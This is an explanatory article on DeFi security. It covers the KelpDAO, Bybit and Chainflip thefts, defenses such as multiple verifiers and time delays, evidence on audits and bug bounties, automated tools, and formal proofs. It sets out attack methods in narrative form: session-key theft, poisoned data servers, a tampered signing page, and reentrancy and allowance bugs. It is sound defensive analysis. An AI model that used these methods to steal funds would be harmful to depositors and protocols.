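The largest DeFi theft of 2026 did not require a flaw in any contract. On April 18, a thief took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO's bridge. RsETH is KelpDAO's token and represents ether that customers have deposited to earn interest. The bridge used a messaging system from the company LayerZero, in which services called verifiers watch one blockchain and sign messages about it for another. Each application chooses how many verifiers must agree. KelpDAO's bridge required only one, which LayerZero itself ran.

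LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack that developed over six weeks. On March 6, the attackers persuaded a LayerZero developer to download code that installed malware. LayerZero required a second login factor on all its systems, but the malware stole session keys, which let the attackers act as someone who had already logged in. They used the keys to reach the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data, and altered two of those servers while they were running. The altered servers sent false data to the verifier but accurate data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.

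The verifier also consulted servers that other companies ran. On April 18, the attackers flooded these with traffic, and the system switched to the two servers the attackers controlled. About an hour later, the verifier signed a message about a transfer that had never taken place, and the bridge released the tokens.

LayerZero's signing keys stayed safe, and the contract correctly confirmed that the signature was genuine. The failures were in the information the verifier signed and the decision to rely on one verifier. OpenZeppelin, which sells the continuous reviews it recommends as a supplement to audits, notes that a normal code audit covers neither. The damage also spread to Aave, a large lender that had made no mistake in its code. The thief deposited 89,567 rsETH there and borrowed $190 million of ether against the tokens, which no longer had anything behind them. OpenZeppelin estimated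 Aave's resulting bad debt at $123 million to $230 million.

The two companies disagreed about who was responsible. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published a day after the theft, called it "a direct consequence of their single-DVN setup" (a DVN is a verifier). According to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, KelpDAO answered that the single-verifier setup was LayerZero's own default and that LayerZero had approved it in private messages. In a later report, LayerZero maintains that KelpDAO had once required two verifiers and changed the setting to one.

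Whoever is right about KelpDAO, its single-verifier setup was common. Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed* reports that about 47% of roughly 2,665 active LayerZero applications used one, with an estimated $4.5 billion at risk. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, LayerZero apologized in May for its response and conceded that it shouldn't have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. No contract-checking tool would have flagged this known weakness.

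LayerZero attributes the KelpDAO theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft fourteen months earlier. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, security firms that LayerZero hired, attribute the KelpDAO theft to North Korea with high confidence and to TraderTraitor with medium confidence.

Bybit kept the money in a smart contract wallet that required approval from several people. Vora and colleagues trace the theft of about $1.4 billion to a developer's computer at Safe, the company whose wallet software Bybit used. The attackers used that computer to insert malicious code into the web page where Bybit's staff approved payments. When the staff approved a routine internal transfer, the page sent a different transaction to the hardware wallets that held their keys, then restored the original details on the screen. The signatures were valid, and the transaction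 they approved replaced the program that controlled Bybit's wallet with the attackers' own, which gave them everything in it. The wallet followed its rules, but those rules allowed its owners to replace the program, which is a weakness of upgradeable contracts.

The April 2026 theft of $285 million from Drift, a trading protocol, has also been linked to social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than breaking software.

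Chainflip, a service for swapping assets between blockchains, shows that faulty code can lead to stolen keys. The keys to its vaults were split among 150 validators, the computers that run its network. Any payment needed 100 of them, and the network replaced the keys every three days, as White explains. On November 21, 2026, a thief still took about $12.6 million, almost everything in Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

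Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The attacker had registered as a new validator the day before the theft, with the minimum deposit. This validator never joined the group that signs payments, but the existing validators accepted network connections from it, as they must from anyone who might join. The attacker apparently used these connections to exploit a memory-safety flaw (one that lets outsiders read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory) in a third-party networking library. This allowed the attacker to run programs on the validators' machines and copy their shares of the keys. Replacing the keys every three days didn't help, because the theft began less than 20 hours after the attacker registered.

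The Chainflip attack exploited a memory-safety flaw, a type of software bug that safer programming languages largely prevent, though it would be classified under compromised keys in a chart of causes. Buterin's argument about safer languages and a small secure core therefore applies to it, if the core includes the validators' networking software as well as the contracts. It's harder to see how proof would have protected Bybit's staff or LayerZero's developer, though better software could make a stolen session or a tampered web page less useful to attackers.

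### Defenses around the contract

One defense is to require several independent verifiers. If thieves have a 1% chance of corrupting any one verifier in a given year, and a bridge requires two whose weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of corrupting both is 1 in 10,000. If both get their information from the same servers, the chance stays near 1 in 100, because one break-in is enough for both. Chainflip had 150 validators, but a flaw in the software they shared meant they provided far fewer than 150 independent checks. The Bybit signers all relied on the same web page.

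LayerZero now refuses to sign for any application that uses it as the only verifier. Its verifier must read the blockchain through several independent providers, and the company is writing a second version of its software so that one bug can't affect both. It also plans to require three verifiers to agree by default. Requiring all three makes theft harder but interruptions more likely. If each verifier is offline 1% of the time, a bridge that needs all three stops about 3% of the time. Requiring any two of three cuts this to about 0.03%, but then a thief needs to corrupt only two.

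The loss of decentralization is subtler. LayerZero used to sign for whatever setup an application chose, but now it decides which setups are acceptable. Applications can still use a single verifier from another company, so the system remains formally open, but LayerZero, a large supplier, has more say over how everyone builds.

Requiring several signers protects against the loss of one key. LayerZero recommends it for any account that can change an application's settings, but the account that controlled KelpDAO's verifier settings was an ordinary address that needed only one approval. Several signers do not help much if they all rely on the same screen, so Vora and colleagues tell signers to check each transaction on the hardware wallet itself. The Bybit staff could have seen a different instruction there. Checking every transaction is tedious, and people cut corners. LayerZero disclosed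 that about three and a half years before the KelpDAO theft, one of its signers had used a company hardware wallet for a personal trade.

Requiring several signers still leaves a small group in control of depositors' money. Depositors have to trust that its members won't collude, lose their keys or give in to pressure, and smart contracts were supposed to replace that kind of trust. A contract that nobody can change avoids this problem, but its bugs can't be fixed.

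With a time delay, a contract announces a change but waits, say, two days before making it. During that time, developers can cancel a change they didn't order, and depositors can withdraw their money if they dislike one the developers did order. A delay on replacing the wallet's program would have given Bybit time to notice what its staff had signed. Delays do little to centralize control, but urgent repairs also have to wait, in full view of any attacker who can work out what they fix. If a team keeps an emergency route around the delay, a thief with stolen keys can use it too.

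Delays on ordinary withdrawals are harder to accept, since customers expect to get their money immediately. A limit on how much can be withdrawn in a given time is less disruptive. KelpDAO blocked further withdrawals within an hour, according to OpenZeppelin, but the thief had already taken the full $292 million in one step. A cap of $15 million an hour would have reduced the loss to about that amount. The drawback is that large customers have to wait longer for their money. In a panic, everyone has to queue, and those who are too late may bear the loss.

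Some limits don't inconvenience honest users. In October 2025, Paxos, which issues a dollar token for PayPal, accidentally created $300 trillion of it during an internal transfer, then destroyed the tokens within minutes. The contract had no maximum, and a simple cap would have stopped the mistake. But limits only work where a contract can enforce them. Anyone who could produce the right signature could move funds from Chainflip's Bitcoin vault, and Bitcoin doesn't support programs flexible enough to apply an hourly cap.

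Pausing a contract stops all activity until someone has investigated. It works only if it happens quickly, and the record is poor. White reports that in November 2026 a thief and several imitators emptied a vault of nearly $3.43 million in a few minutes, and the investment firm K3 Capital paused it some 40 minutes later. The lender Seneca lost $6.4 million in February 2024, and its developers had written pause functions that nobody could call.

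Chainflip might have prevented part of its loss by responding faster. Eight minutes after the first Bitcoin payment, a monitor sent an automatic warning to an internal channel, but it alerted no one because the monitor was still on trial and had produced false alarms. The thief took more than $4 million from the Ethereum vault 22 minutes later. A pause alone wouldn't have prevented this, since the thief was signing payments outside the network. Replacing the keys might have, if the thief had failed to copy the new ones. Chainflip's team eventually replaced them in less than 12 minutes, but started an hour after the Ethereum vault was empty.

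Connecting such a monitor to an automatic shutdown would remove the human delay, but every false alarm would stop the service, and an attacker who learned to trigger one could shut it down at will. If a person decides instead, that person can block every customer's money, and a government or a criminal may try to force the decision.

The strongest emergency power is to freeze stolen money after it has left the victim. In November 2025, the thief who robbed Balancer also took about $3 million from Beets, a copy of Balancer on a blockchain called Sonic. Sonic's operators used a privileged contract to set the thief's balance of Sonic's own currency to zero and replace the code at the thief's address. They expected this to stop the thief from paying transaction fees. But the stolen tokens could also be moved with a signed permission submitted from another address, and the thief used one to move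 them out despite the freeze.

After the KelpDAO theft, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, froze 30,766 ether. While Arbitrum's members were voting on whether to release it to a fund for restoring the backing of rsETH, people who described themselves as victims of earlier North Korean hacks sued to seize it, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*. A court temporarily barred the release, and Aave filed an emergency motion to lift the order. The council's power to freeze the ether kept it from the thief, but also exposed it to a lawsuit from people with claims against North Korea. Buterin's "d" stands for both decentralized and defensive, and in emergencies those goals can conflict.

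## Do audits, bug bounties and automatic tools prevent exploits?

Audits, bug bounties and automatic tools uncover many serious flaws before thieves can use them, but the evidence that they reduce thefts is much weaker. The largest study of the question found no reliable difference in later hacks between protocols that were audited before launch and those that weren't. It credits the biggest audit firms and bounty programs with fewer hacks, though its methods can't rule out other explanations. When researchers ran five automatic tools on contracts that thieves had exploited, the tools found the flaw in fewer than one case in ten.

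### Audits, contests and bounties

In an ordinary audit, developers pay a security firm to examine their code, usually before launch. The fee is fixed, however many flaws the firm finds. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The reviewers read the code, scan it with automatic tools and run it in a test environment. They also look for ways to profit from the protocol's financial rules, such as how it values collateral. The developers then fix what they can, the reviewers check the fixes, and the firm issues a report. Auditors need no license and follow no common standard.

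In an audit contest, developers open their code to outside reviewers, who compete for shares of a prize pool. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, examined 113 contests held on Code4rena between April 2021 and June 2022. Judges decided which reports were valid and how serious each flaw was. Reviewers who reported the same flaw each earned less, so the contests paid best for flaws that few others found.

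Those contests found 341 serious flaws that an outsider could have exploited, about three per project, and paid $6.7 million in prizes, or about $20,000 per flaw. The average breach in Landsman and colleagues' sample cost more than $20 million, so the prizes were worth paying even if only one flaw in a thousand would have led to a breach of that size.

A bug bounty usually starts after launch and has no end date. On Immunefi, the largest platform, developers list the contracts the bounty covers and the highest reward for each level of severity. Researchers who find a flaw report it privately, often after demonstrating the attack on a private copy of the blockchain. The largest reward on record, $10 million in 2022, was for a flaw in the Wormhole bridge.

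| | Audit | Contest | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before launch | Before launch | After launch |
| How long | 2 to 4 weeks | 3 to 7 days | No end date |
| Who looks | A team of 2 to 4 | About 70 people on average | Anyone |
| What developers pay for | The review, at a fixed fee | A prize pool, shared by finders | Each valid report |

Audits, bug bounties and automatic tools all leave a lot uncovered. An audit applies to one version of the code, and developers often change it afterward. A good report includes a fingerprint of the audited version, but ordinary users can hardly tell whether it matches the deployed contract, according to Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee*. Bug-finding contests pay the most for the worst flaws, so participants have less reason to point out a fragile design that nobody can exploit yet. Reviews of contract code also don't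 cover the staff, servers and web pages that thieves used to rob Bybit and KelpDAO.

Few protocols use more than one kind of review before launch. In Landsman and colleagues' sample, 46% of protocols had an audit by launch and 4% had a bounty or contest. After launch, bounty hunters did 77% of the reviews, so they are often the only outsiders looking at later changes.

### What auditors miss

Several teams can review the same code and miss the same flaw. In November 2023, a thief exploited Raft, which issued a dollar token, through a flaw that allowed unlimited token creation. Trail of Bits, one of the best-known security firms, and the contest platform Hats Finance had both audited the contracts. Later that month, the exchange KyberSwap lost about $48 million after an audit by ChainSecurity and a contest on the platform Sherlock. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin told Blockworks that Trail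 of Bits had missed Raft's bug but had advised the team to improve its testing. He said some teams ignore such advice.

Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, in *DeFi Auditing*, checked what auditors had written about contracts that thieves later exploited. They collected 189 exploited vulnerabilities from attacks between April 2018 and April 2022, of which 43 were in audited projects and 140 in unaudited ones. For the 43 audited cases, they compared the audit report with the flaw that the thief had used:

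| What the audit report contained | Cases |
|---|---|
| The flaw itself | 7 |
| A search for that kind of flaw, without finding it | 11 |
| No mention of it | 25 |

Most of the failures therefore happened because auditors did not look for the flaw or did not write it down. Developers also left three of the seven reported flaws unfixed and fixed another only partly.

These counts can't show whether audits prevent thefts without data on how common audits were among projects that were never robbed. If a quarter of all projects had an audit, audited projects were about as likely as unaudited ones to suffer an exploited flaw. If half did, audited projects were less than a third as likely.

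### Do audited protocols suffer fewer hacks?

The October 2025 draft of a study by Landsman and colleagues links nearly 10,000 audit reports and more than 300 security breaches to 4,108 DeFi protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 4% of the protocols were hacked within six months of launch. Nearly 80% of the hacks came in those first six months, so a review before launch is well timed to prevent most of them.

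Audited protocols were about 36% more likely to be hacked than unaudited ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to selection bias, since teams with more to lose are more likely both to buy an audit and to attract thieves.

This bias can be strong. Suppose that an audit halves every protocol's risk of a hack, and that complicated protocols are ten times as risky as simple ones and buy audits far more often.

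| | Audited | Hacks | Unaudited | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated protocols | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Simple protocols | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| All protocols | 1,000 | 41 (4.1%) | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) |

The bottom row alone makes audits look harmful. The real groups differed in a similar way. About 25% of audited protocols used an oracle, compared with 12% of unaudited ones, and 34% ran on several blockchains, compared with 16%. Audited protocols also typically held about four times as much money at launch.

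The researchers tried to remove the bias by estimating from such features how likely each protocol was to get an audit, then pairing audited protocols with unaudited ones that had a similar estimated likelihood. In the 1,425 pairs, audited protocols were about 16% more likely to be hacked, a gap that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from an 18% reduction in risk to a 62% increase, so a modest benefit remains possible. A large one, such as the halving in the example, is unlikely unless unmeasured differences between the groups hide it.

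Matching can only balance recorded features. A team may buy an audit because it knows its code is unusually intricate or was written in a hurry. To deal with such hidden differences, economists look for an instrument, a factor that makes some protocols more likely to get an audit but affects their risk of theft only through the audit.

The instrument was an FBI warning in August 2022 that advised DeFi investors to check whether a protocol had had an independent audit. The warning was expected to matter most for protocols whose token holders vote on decisions, because those voters could demand an audit. Audits became more common among these protocols, by 11 percentage points relative to the others. But the estimated effect of audits on hacks had a standard error four times the size of the estimate, so it is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

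The data could hide a real benefit of audits for two reasons. First, the breaches include thefts that no review of contract code would have stopped, such as the $615 million taken from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 with stolen validator keys. Second, earlier research that Landsman and colleagues cite found that audits attract deposits, so an audit can remove flaws from a contract while making it a more valuable target.

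### Do the biggest firms and bounties do better?

The study reports better results for top-tier auditors, which it defines as the three firms that had audited the most new protocols over the previous six months. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken dominated at first, and Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist joined them later. The label measures popularity, so a small firm with excellent reviewers counts as bottom-tier.

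Without a correction for selection, clients of top-tier audit firms were about 45% more likely to be hacked than unaudited protocols. One of three corrections, which adjusts for the kinds of protocols that choose to have an audit, showed no difference between top-tier firms and others.

Another study uses the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an instrument. The researchers reasoned that teams with public code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, could now check more of their own work and needed expensive auditors less. After the release, these teams were 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier firm. From this, the researchers conclude that top-tier audits reduce the chance of a hack. They also claim that these audits reduce losses, but in the main analysis that estimate is barely larger than its standard error.

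The last correction uses differences between blockchains. On some, many protocols let token holders vote on decisions, and the researchers expected those communities to check each other's code, making a top-tier auditor less needed. This method also shows fewer hacks and smaller losses with top-tier firms. But it covers only 192 protocols, and at the study's average rate about eight would have been hacked within six months, so a few cases could change the result.

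For bounties, the researchers followed the protocols month by month. A protocol's chance of a hack was 1.7 percentage points lower when it had a bounty. This comparison would favor bounties even if they had no effect, because most hacks happen soon after launch and bounties usually start later. The analysis adjusts for the calendar year but not for the protocol's age. The study also found that many protocols start a bounty because they have been hacked, so those hacks fall in the period before the bounty.

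The ChatGPT instrument was also meant to solve this problem, because teams with public code became more likely to run a bounty after ChatGPT's release. With this instrument, the estimated effect of a bounty is to lower the chance of a hack within six months by about 28 percentage points. Only about 4% of protocols were hacked in their first six months, so a bounty can't lower a typical protocol's risk by that much.

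Using one instrument for both questions is a more serious problem because it requires two assumptions that can't both be true. One is that ChatGPT affected hacks only by changing whether teams hired a top-tier auditor, and the other is that it affected them only by changing whether teams ran a bounty. ChatGPT may also have changed the risk directly, by helping teams find their own bugs or helping thieves find them.

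The results also conflict. If fewer top-tier audits led to more hacks, teams with public code must have suffered more hacks after ChatGPT appeared, but if more bounties led to fewer hacks, those teams must have suffered fewer. Both patterns can occur in the data because the analyses cover different samples, but the conflict makes it hard to trust either result as a measure of what one kind of review achieves.

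It is still plausible that better auditors and bug bounties prevent some thefts, but the evidence is much weaker than the study's summary suggests. *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024), a shorter account by one of the same researchers, calls the evidence descriptive and reports no significant link between an audit at launch and later breaches. It doesn't claim that top-tier audit firms or bounties reduce hacks.

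Auditors lose market share only briefly after a protocol they audited is hacked. Firms lost about 4 percentage points, roughly a fifth of a top-tier firm's average share, in the three months after such a hack, and the loss was no longer detectable after six months. Customers usually don't learn about the hacks an auditor prevented, so they have little to judge by except the hacks that happened.

### What a flaw is worth to its finder

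Someone who finds a flaw can report it for a bounty or exploit it to steal funds. Suppose they could steal a sum S, expect to keep a share k of it, and would pay L to avoid the risk of prison and life as a fugitive. A purely selfish finder will report the flaw only when the bounty B is greater than kS − L.

A thief who expects to keep 30% of the $50 million in a contract gains $15 million by stealing it, compared with at most $1 million from the bug bounty. Reporting the bug is the better choice only for someone who would give up more than $14 million to avoid the legal risk. If the contract holds $2 million, stealing brings in $600,000, so a $1 million bounty pays better even for someone with no fear of the law. A bounty with a fixed cap therefore protects a protocol less as its deposits grow.

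Bug bounties are small compared with the money at stake. Zhang and colleagues found 15 exploitable flaws in live contracts and earned $102,660 for reporting them. Thieves could have used the flaws to take up to $22.52 million, more than 200 times as much. Even someone who expected to keep only 1% of that money could have expected to make more than twice as much by stealing it as by reporting the flaws.

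Stolen money is hard to keep because anyone can trace it on the public ledger. The person who took more than $600 million from Poly Network, a bridge, in August 2021 returned most of it after the company offered a $500,000 reward and promised immunity. The GMX thief returned the money for a reward of about $4 million. These settlements recover money for depositors, but they weaken bug bounties. If a protocol pays more to a thief who negotiates than to a researcher who reports a bug, anyone who finds one and expects a deal gains more by taking the money first.

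Legal risk is a stronger deterrent for a researcher with a career and a known name than for the North Korean groups that investigators blame for the KelpDAO and Bybit thefts. Those groups have little to fear from prosecutors, so a bounty would have to match almost everything they expect to keep to deter them. Bounties are better at recruiting honest people to look for flaws, who may find one before such a group does.

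Researchers seeking bounties are at a financial disadvantage to attackers. In the earlier example of a $125,000 search of a $10 million contract, an attacker who keeps 30% of the stolen money breaks even with about a 4% chance of success. A researcher who spends the same amount in the hope of a $1 million bounty needs a 12.5% chance. Theft can therefore justify a more expensive search than a bounty can, although a bounty may attract many researchers who each spend much less.

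Developers could raise bug bounties, but they don't bear most of the loss from an exploit. Removing a 5% chance of a $50 million theft is worth $2.5 million to depositors, which may be more than the developers can afford from their fees.

Bug bounty platforms give more flattering estimates. Landsman and colleagues repeat a claim that Immunefi has prevented $25 billion in potential losses, with more than $90 million in rewards paid by 2024. The $25 billion is more than two and a half times the total recorded losses from DeFi thefts. Reaching that figure requires assuming that a thief would have found nearly every reported flaw and taken all the money it exposed.

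### How automatic tools look for flaws

Static analysis examines a program without running it. A tool converts the code into a map showing what each function reads, changes and calls, and in what order. It then compares every path through the map with a list of dangerous patterns and reports each match for a person to judge.

A tool can recognize the pattern of reentrancy, the flaw behind the GMX theft, by looking for paths on which a contract sends money before it updates its records. Suppose a withdrawal function checks that a customer has 10 coins, sends them, and only then sets the customer's balance to zero. The customer can be a program that responds to the payment by requesting another withdrawal. The recorded balance is still 10 coins, so the contract pays again.

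An automatic check takes seconds and covers paths that a tester might never try. But it doesn't account for the contract's purpose, so it may flag a payment that only a trusted administrator can trigger, and it will miss an interest rate that is ten times too high.

Fuzzing runs a program many times with generated inputs. The developer loads the contract into a simulated blockchain and specifies a property that should always hold. The fuzzer generates a sequence of calls from several simulated users, chooses the amounts, and checks the property after each call. If a sequence reaches code that earlier ones missed, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations. When the property fails, the fuzzer shortens the sequence to the fewest calls that still cause the failure and shows it to the developer.

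A fuzzer that tested the solvency rule missing from Euler could have exposed the flaw. Three calls are enough to break the rule: deposit, borrow heavily against the deposit, and give part of the deposit to the reserve. If a contract has 20 functions, three random calls match this sequence once in 8,000 tries on average. The amounts must also be suitable, but a computer can make a very large number of attempts.

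Balancer's rounding error would be harder to find. It mattered only when a pool held a handful of units, and numbers in Ethereum contracts can have up to 78 digits. A fuzzer that chose amounts evenly across that range would practically never try a number as small as 17. Good fuzzers therefore deliberately test extreme values such as zero and one, but they can still miss a rare combination.

Symbolic execution, a third technique, treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves equations to find values that lead to a harmful result. It can find a rare value directly, but the number of equations grows quickly with the size of the program.

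### How much do the tools catch?

Trail of Bits' *246 Findings From our Smart Contract Audits* (2019) sorted the findings from 23 of the firm's audits by whether a tool could detect them. The firm judged that tools could catch 21 of the 27 worst flaws, those that were both severe and easy to exploit. But almost half of all 246 findings seemed undetectable by any tool, even with much better technology.

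The estimate was for tools that somebody could build with enough effort, and many of the detections depended on a property written for the particular contract. Trail of Bits also sells audits and makes Slither, a widely used static analyzer, so both halves of the result suited its business. Projects whose developers had written more tests for their own code didn't have fewer flaws. The sample was small, but the finding is plausible because developers rarely test for problems they haven't imagined.

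Zhang and colleagues collected 516 flaws from 2021 and 2022 to see what existing tools could detect. Of these, 462 came from Code4rena contests and 54 from reports of attacks and bounties. They kept the 385 that an outside user could exploit through the contract itself and compared them with the types of flaw that 37 published tools and methods could recognize. About 80% were of types that none of these tools or methods could recognize, both in the contests and in live contracts.

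They explain this by a difference between smart contracts and other software. In most programs, security flaws take a few general forms, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data, and a tool can look for those forms in any program. A wrong calculation is usually an annoyance, but in a contract that holds money it can itself be the security flaw. A tool can detect that flaw only if it can check the result against the correct one.

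A flaw in a token from Redacted Cartel shows the problem. Token contracts let an owner give someone else permission to spend a certain number of tokens, and reduce that number as the person spends. When Redacted's contract made this reduction, it looked up the wrong person's permission. If Alice had allowed Bob to spend 10 of her tokens, Eve, a stranger, could ask the contract to move zero tokens from Alice to Bob. The contract would subtract zero from Bob's permission of 10 and record the result as Eve's, letting her spend 10 of Alice's tokens.

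Every step in this code is legitimate by itself. Only someone who understands what a permission means can see the mistake, and several audits and automatic scans missed it. The researcher who reported it earned $560,000.

Zhang and colleagues thought that developers could build general detectors for about 60% of the flaws that tools missed, because those flaws have recognizable symptoms. They thought the other 40% were too specific to individual projects for general detectors to catch.

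Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, ran five tools on the contracts exploited in 127 real attacks, which caused $2.3 billion in total losses. The tools were two symbolic executors, a static analyzer, a fuzzer and a linter, which checks code for bad practices. The fuzzer ran only general checks, because the researchers chose tools that need no input from a developer.

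The tools could recognize the type of flaw in 32 of the attacks and found the actual flaw in 11, just under 9% of all attacks in the sample. Those 11 attacks caused about $149 million in losses, or 6% of the total. All 11 were reentrancy attacks, out of 13 in the sample. Slither found all 11 and was the only tool to find ten of them. A tool can therefore find most flaws of one kind and still make little difference to total losses.

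The 9% understates what tools contribute, because flaws that tools catch before launch don't lead to attacks and so aren't in the sample. Trail of Bits' estimate of 78% overstates it, because it refers to tools that didn't exist yet and flaws that experts had already found.

False alarms limit the benefit further. The linter reported one type of error in five of the robbed contracts, and all five reports were wrong. Chaliasos and colleagues also surveyed 49 developers and auditors, and 76% of the auditors spent at most a fifth of their working time on tools. An auditor who has to dismiss dozens of harmless warnings may be better off reading the code.

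These measurements cover tools from 2023 and earlier. Tools that check a project's own rules were already spreading by then. Foundry, a toolkit for writing contracts, had recently added a fuzzer that tests properties written by the developer, and 59% of the developers in the survey used a tool that could find errors in a contract's logic. Chaliasos and colleagues estimated that tools of this kind, including formal verification, could have prevented 47 of the 127 attacks and $1.1 billion in losses. This is an upper limit because they counted attacks of a suitable type without running the tools. The tools would also have worked only if someone had written the right property.

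Writing that property is now the harder part. In the survey, 40% of respondents said it was the developers' job, 20% said the auditors', 29% said both and 11% weren't sure. Language models may make this easier, since they can read a contract's code and documentation and suggest what the contract should do.

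## What does a formal proof about a contract establish?

A formal proof establishes that a contract has a stated property in every situation that a mathematical model of the contract allows, whereas a test checks only particular inputs. The proof doesn't cover properties that nobody wrote down, and it may not apply to the real contract if the model leaves something out.

Producing a proof usually takes several rounds. Someone writes the property, a tool translates it and the contract into logic, and a person or program looks for a proof. If the search finds a counterexample, the developers change the contract or the property and try again.

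### A toy lender

Take a hypothetical lender with a single currency. It records each customer's deposits, D, and debt, B, and lets customers owe up to 90% of their deposits. Each of its three functions acts on the caller's own account:

```
deposit(x):  add x to D
borrow(x):   stop unless 10·(B + x) ≤ 9·D;  add x to B
donate(x):   stop unless x ≤ D;  subtract x from D;  add x to the reserve
```

The developers want an invariant under which no call may leave an account owing more than its collateral allows. In logical notation it is

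∀a: 10·B(a) ≤ 9·D(a)

where ∀a means "for every account a". Whole-number multipliers avoid fractions.

The proof works by induction. The developers show that the invariant holds at launch, and that if it holds before a call to any function, it also holds afterward. It then holds after any number of calls in any order. A call changes only the caller's account, so each function needs a single argument, called a proof obligation:

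| Step | What holds before | What must hold afterward | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | D = 0 and B = 0 | 10·0 ≤ 9·0 | Yes |
| deposit(x) | 10·B ≤ 9·D | 10·B ≤ 9·(D + x) | Yes |
| borrow(x) | 10·B ≤ 9·D and 10·(B + x) ≤ 9·D | 10·(B + x) ≤ 9·D | Yes |
| donate(x) | 10·B ≤ 9·D and x ≤ D | 10·B ≤ 9·(D – x) | No |

A deposit only raises the right-hand side, and the borrow function already checks the exact condition required. The donate function checks only that the customer has enough deposits to give away.

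An automatic tool finds this gap with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"). For donate, it looks for values that meet the conditions before the call and break the invariant afterward:

10·B ≤ 9·D,  x ≤ D,  10·B > 9·(D – x)

One solution is D = 100, B = 80 and x = 20. Before the donation, the customer owes 80 and may owe up to 90. Afterward, the customer has 80 in deposits and still owes 80, but may owe only up to 72. Anyone can replay these numbers to confirm the flaw. If the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the obligation. It does this by reasoning about the inequalities, since each variable can take 2^256 values, too many to try one by one.

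Developers can fix `donate` by making it revert unless 10·B ≤ 9·(D – x). The proof obligation then follows immediately. Euler's donation function lacked such a check when a thief took $197 million.

Some counterexamples start from states that the contract can never reach. Suppose the lender's arithmetic wraps around, so that adding 1 to the largest possible number gives 0. The solver can then find a counterexample for deposit by starting with D at that maximum and B = 1, because depositing one more unit leaves the customer with no deposits and a debt. The contract can't reach this state because nobody owns that many coins, but the invariant doesn't include that fact. Certora (2022), which sells verification tools, describes the usual remedy as strengthening the invariant. Here the developers could add that total deposits never exceed the number of coins in existence, and prove the longer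 invariant.

Assuming a fact without proving it is much riskier. If a developer tells the tool to consider only donors with no debt, the tool will report `donate` as safe, but the contract will be just as vulnerable. Certora's *Preserved blocks* warns that such assumptions can hide violations and recommends assuming only invariants that the user also proves.

Developers also have to investigate a strange counterexample before dismissing it. *When Invariants Aren't*, by Barry and Kirstein, describes what happened when the lending protocol MakerDAO checked the best-known equation behind its dollar token, DAI. The total of all DAI balances was supposed to equal borrowers' debt plus unbacked debt. People had believed this since 2018, and some thought it could be proved mathematically. By May 2022, about $6.5 billion of DAI was in circulation.

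MakerDAO's contract calculates debt for each type of collateral as a base amount times a rate, which grows with interest. The Certora Prover found a case in which the recorded debt jumped although the contract had issued no DAI. The case began with a positive base amount and a rate of zero, and calling a setup function then changed the rate to one. The team realized that this starting state was possible, because another function could push the rate back to zero after lending had begun. Only MakerDAO's governance and trusted contracts could call the two functions, so no money was at risk, and the team planned a fix for later deployments. Its original proofs could not reveal the problem because they covered functions one at a time, and the failure required two.

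### What the user has to trust

The main approaches differ in how they find a proof and in which parts of the process could be wrong without anyone noticing.

| Approach | What it analyzes | What finds the proof | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certora Prover | Compiled code | Automatic solvers | Certora's translation and simplifications, and the solvers |
| K framework | Compiled code | K's prover, helped by added lemmas | The formal semantics, the prover and the lemmas |
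| Move Prover | Programs in the language Move | An automatic solver | The translation into logic, and the solver |
| Lean or Rocq | Whatever the user defines in the proof language | A person or an AI model | A small proof checker, and the match between the definitions and the real contract |

The Certora Prover automatically checks a contract against rules written in a separate file. It returns a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout doesn't show whether the rule holds. It analyzes bytecode, the compiled instructions that Ethereum's computers run, so its user doesn't have to trust the compiler.

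In July 2023, thieves exploited a compiler bug to take tens of millions of dollars from several pools at the exchange Curve. The pools were written in Vyper, and their developers had put one shared lock on every function that moved deposits. Three versions of the Vyper compiler created a separate lock for each function instead, so a thief could call one function while another was still running. Baek points out in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) that a proof about the source code that relied on the compiler would have shown that the lock worked.

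The K framework starts from a formal semantics, a precise mathematical description of what each instruction does. *KEVM* (Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues, 2018) provides one for the whole Ethereum virtual machine, the abstract computer that every node on the network simulates. Park, Zhang and colleagues then generated a verifier from it and added simplifications and lemmas to make it faster (*A Formal Verification Tool for Ethereum VM Bytecode*, 2018). K can also generate an interpreter from a semantics, so developers can run test programs to check whether the description behaves like the real machine (*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, 2019).

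The Move Prover checks programs written in Move, a language that Facebook's parent company developed for its Diem blockchain and that other blockchains, such as Aptos, later adopted. Developers write specifications beside the code and run the prover as routinely as a compiler. Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues report in *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (2021) that it checked all of Diem's Move code in a few minutes. Code changes had to pass this check before developers could merge them.

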